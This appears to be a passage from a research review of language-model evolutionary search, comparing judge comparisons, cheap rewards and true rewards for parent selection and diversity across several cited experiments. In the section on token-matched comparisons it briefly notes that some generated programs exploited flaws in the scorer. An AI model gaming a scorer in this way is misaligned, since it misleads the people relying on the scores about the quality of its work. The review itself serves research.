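Even true scores can mislead a search if they are not on a common scale. Luo and colleagues showed this by replaying 24 finished searches with less information. The first ten candidates in each search had scores from all 300 tasks, while later candidates had scores from only the 60 tasks whose results varied most between candidates. Simple averages put the candidates in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.865 to the full scores. A statistical model that converted everything to the 300-task scale did no better by that measure (0.862). But the ten candidates that looked best by simple averages fell short of the true best ten by about 1.0 point on average, compared with 0.4 for the model's top ten. Parent selection depends on these top candidates, and mistakes about them barely affect a correlation over the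 whole pool.

### Choosing parents without a reward

Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating how much a true reward helps in choosing parents, in their experiments on evolving programs. They kept their gate, in which a judge compares each new program with its parent, and chose parents using no reward, a reward from a few small instances of the task, or the full reward. In another variant, the judge scored each program separately, and these scores replaced both the comparisons and the reward.

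They tested the variants in two existing systems, ADRS and the one from *ShinkaEvolve* (2025). Circle packing means fitting circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Transaction scheduling means ordering database operations so that they finish sooner. Qwen3-8B wrote all the programs. Higher scores are better.

| Task and system | Judge | Original system, full reward | Separate scores | Gate, no reward | Gate, cheap reward | Gate, full reward |
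|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, ADRS | Qwen3-8B | 1.92 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Circles, ADRS | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.16 | 2.25 |
| Circles, ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3-8B | 1.79 | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| Circles, ShinkaEvolve | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 2.26 |
| Scheduling, ADRS | Qwen3-8B | 3,937 | 3,322 | 3,663 | 3,597 | 3,922 |
| Scheduling, ADRS | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,788 | 3,175 | 3,257 | 3,290 | 3,636 |

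The original systems use no judge, so the difference between the two figures for each one roughly shows how much results vary between runs. In circle packing, that difference is 0.12 or 0.13. The search without a reward is always within that distance of the original, so on this task comparisons alone did about as well as full access to the reward.

Circle packing scored best with both the gate and the full reward, reaching 2.25 or 2.26 in all four cases. Both the gate and the signal for parent selection seem to matter, although Liu and colleagues conclude from the same figures that the gate makes the difference, not the signal. With the same gate, taking the reward away from parent selection lowered the result by 0.31 to 0.39, roughly as much as the gate had added.

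Removing the reward did more harm in transaction scheduling, where the scores were 7 and 14 per cent below the original system's. Using a reward computed on a few small instances didn't help, perhaps because they are a poor guide to a good schedule for the full task. On two further tasks, signal processing and counting prime numbers, all the variants scored about the same, so we can't tell from those tasks which signal is better.

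The judge's separate scores gave the worst result in every row of the table, so an agent without a true reward would have lost nothing here by using comparisons instead of absolute scores. But the variant with separate scores differs in both the gate and parent selection, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the worse results. The table also gives only final results, and a search may have generated better programs earlier and lost them.

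*HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has agents propose existing drugs for 34 types of cancer. The search keeps six hypotheses and writes six more in each of three rounds. A judge compares every pair, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a ranking. To choose a parent, the search draws two hypotheses at random and takes the higher-ranked one. The researchers compared this rule with choosing parents at random. After the search, they scored the hypotheses with two biological databases that the judge had not used. DepMap shows how strongly a cancer's cells depend on the genes that a drug targets, and Open Targets collects evidence linking those genes to the disease.

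| Effect of choosing parents by comparison | DepMap | Open Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest hypothesis in the population | +0.088 | +0.218 |
| Average hypothesis | +0.075 | +0.128 |
| Best hypothesis | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Hypothesis that the search returned | +0.090 | +0.156 |

The comparisons evidently carried information, since choosing parents at random led to weaker populations. But they did not improve the best hypothesis the search found. The returned hypothesis probably improved because the judge, which often fails to pick the best one, had fewer bad ones to choose from. Convergence could produce the same pattern. If all six hypotheses came to propose the same fairly good drug, the average and minimum would rise while the maximum stayed the same.

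The judge's own ranking is no substitute for these outside measures. The average fitness it assigned to the population rose in all 94 runs, from 50 at the start to an average of 112 after three rounds. But the Open Targets evidence for the proposed drugs, adjusted for drugs that score well against many cancers, peaked after the second round and then fell slightly.

### Losing variety

A judge can make a search worse by always keeping the same kind of candidate. The clearest sign of this comes from an experiment by Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026). *EvoOtter* compares three ways of choosing which candidates to keep in the same search. The search writes tests that reproduce a reported bug. A correct test fails on the current program and passes once the bug is fixed. The search starts with eight tests, keeps four, has a model rewrite them, keeps two, has the model rewrite those, and returns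 one.

The standard version makes many small changes to the program and keeps the tests whose output changes most often. The frequency of these changes is measured by running code, but is only a stand-in for the true reward, because the corrected program isn't available during the search. In the second version, a language-model judge reads the bug report, the tests and their output, and picks the half to keep. The third version picks at random. Ahmed and colleagues later used the developers' fixes to check every test, including the discarded ones.

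The last two columns of the table show how often rewriting produced a correct test in groups where every test had been wrong.

| How the search chose survivors | Final test correct, TDD-Bench | Final test correct, SWE-Rebench | Correct test from an all-wrong group, TDD-Bench | Correct test from an all-wrong group, SWE-Rebench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running changed programs | 65.9% | 51.9% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
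| Judge | 63.9% | 48.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Random | 64.4% | 49.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |

At first the judge was the best of the three at keeping correct tests, but it fell behind in later rounds and ended up no better than random choice. On TDD-Bench, when the groups it had chosen contained no correct test, they were only half as likely to yield one. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the judge tends to choose particular kinds of test, which leaves the model less varied material to combine. The judge had been told to select for variety as well as quality.

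Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how varied the tests were. The groups also contain different bugs. If the judge succeeded on the easier bugs in the first round, its all-wrong groups would contain harder ones, and fewer of them would yield a correct test under any rule. On SWE-Rebench, the difference is small enough to be chance. The judge also chose a set of tests at once, so a search that compares pairs might behave differently.

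In groups where every candidate was wrong, random choice did as well as the code-based score. Even a good ranking can't identify a correct candidate when there is none, so the search depends on having varied candidates. This is a reason to keep some low-ranked candidates on hard problems, where the judge's rankings are also least reliable.

Variety also disappears for reasons unrelated to the judge. Karlekar and colleagues, whose Duel-Evolve compares answers in a pool, found that their model kept writing the same programs. On some problems, the search had to discard half of a new batch as duplicates. They raised the model's temperature from 0.7, which they used for mathematics, to 1.2. They think this also explains why independent sampling did relatively well on their programming problems.

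A search can lose diversity even with a true reward. *MadEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to improve algorithms for cosmology, with an evaluator that measures how well each one works. The search splits its programs into separate groups, called islands, so that they can develop differently. In several early runs, all the islands still converged on nearly identical programs.

UPA's similarity penalty is a partial defence. It compares a prompt's text only with its siblings' text, so two distant branches can still produce the same prompt. Text is also a crude measure of variety, since differently worded prompts may lead to the same answers.

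### How well do searches explore with scores?

Giving up true scores can lose at most the benefit they bring, which is small on many tasks. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five programming tasks. Researchers usually give each method the same number of candidate programs, but evolution puts earlier programs into the prompt, so it uses about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. When Oved and colleagues matched the tokens and removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scorer, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 cases. In the other three, all on one task, it still led by 23 to 28 per cent.

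Comparisons could therefore match true scores on most of these tasks because neither helps much. A useful test needs a task on which guided search clearly beats sampling. Circle packing is a good candidate, since *ShinkaEvolve* found that choosing parents by their true scores beat both random search and hill climbing on that task.

Absolute scores from a trained evaluator are less helpful than true ones. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested tree searches guided by a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The searches did no better than best-of-N and used more compute. The scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, so they were a poor guide to which unfinished solutions to continue. Among the tree searches, a version of MCTS that used only the scores of finished solutions had the best average rank.

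A trained evaluator can reduce coverage. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared search guided by such an evaluator with repeated sampling. The guided search was more efficient with few candidates, but repeated sampling overtook it with many, because the evaluator sometimes discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

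No published study seems to have replaced the true scores in a language-model search with comparisons, kept the rest of the search fixed, and measured coverage or variety as well as the final result. Each existing experiment does only part of this. Joppen and colleagues compared scores and preferences on the 8-puzzle, but they used two somewhat different searches and counted only games won. *Pointwise or Pairwise* trained one model on values and one on orderings, then reported only how accurately each guided a search. Luo and colleagues tracked the candidates, but varied only the amount of ground truth. Ahmed and colleagues also tracked the candidates, but had neither a true reward nor pairwise comparisons during the search.

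Someone could fill the gap by running UPA's search with the judge and again with the labels, then scoring every prompt in both trees on questions that neither search used. The score of the best prompt in each tree would show coverage, and differences in which questions the prompts get right would show variety. The share of iterations that went to the branch with the best prompt would show allocation. Each search would need many repeats, since a single run can find or miss a good prompt by luck.
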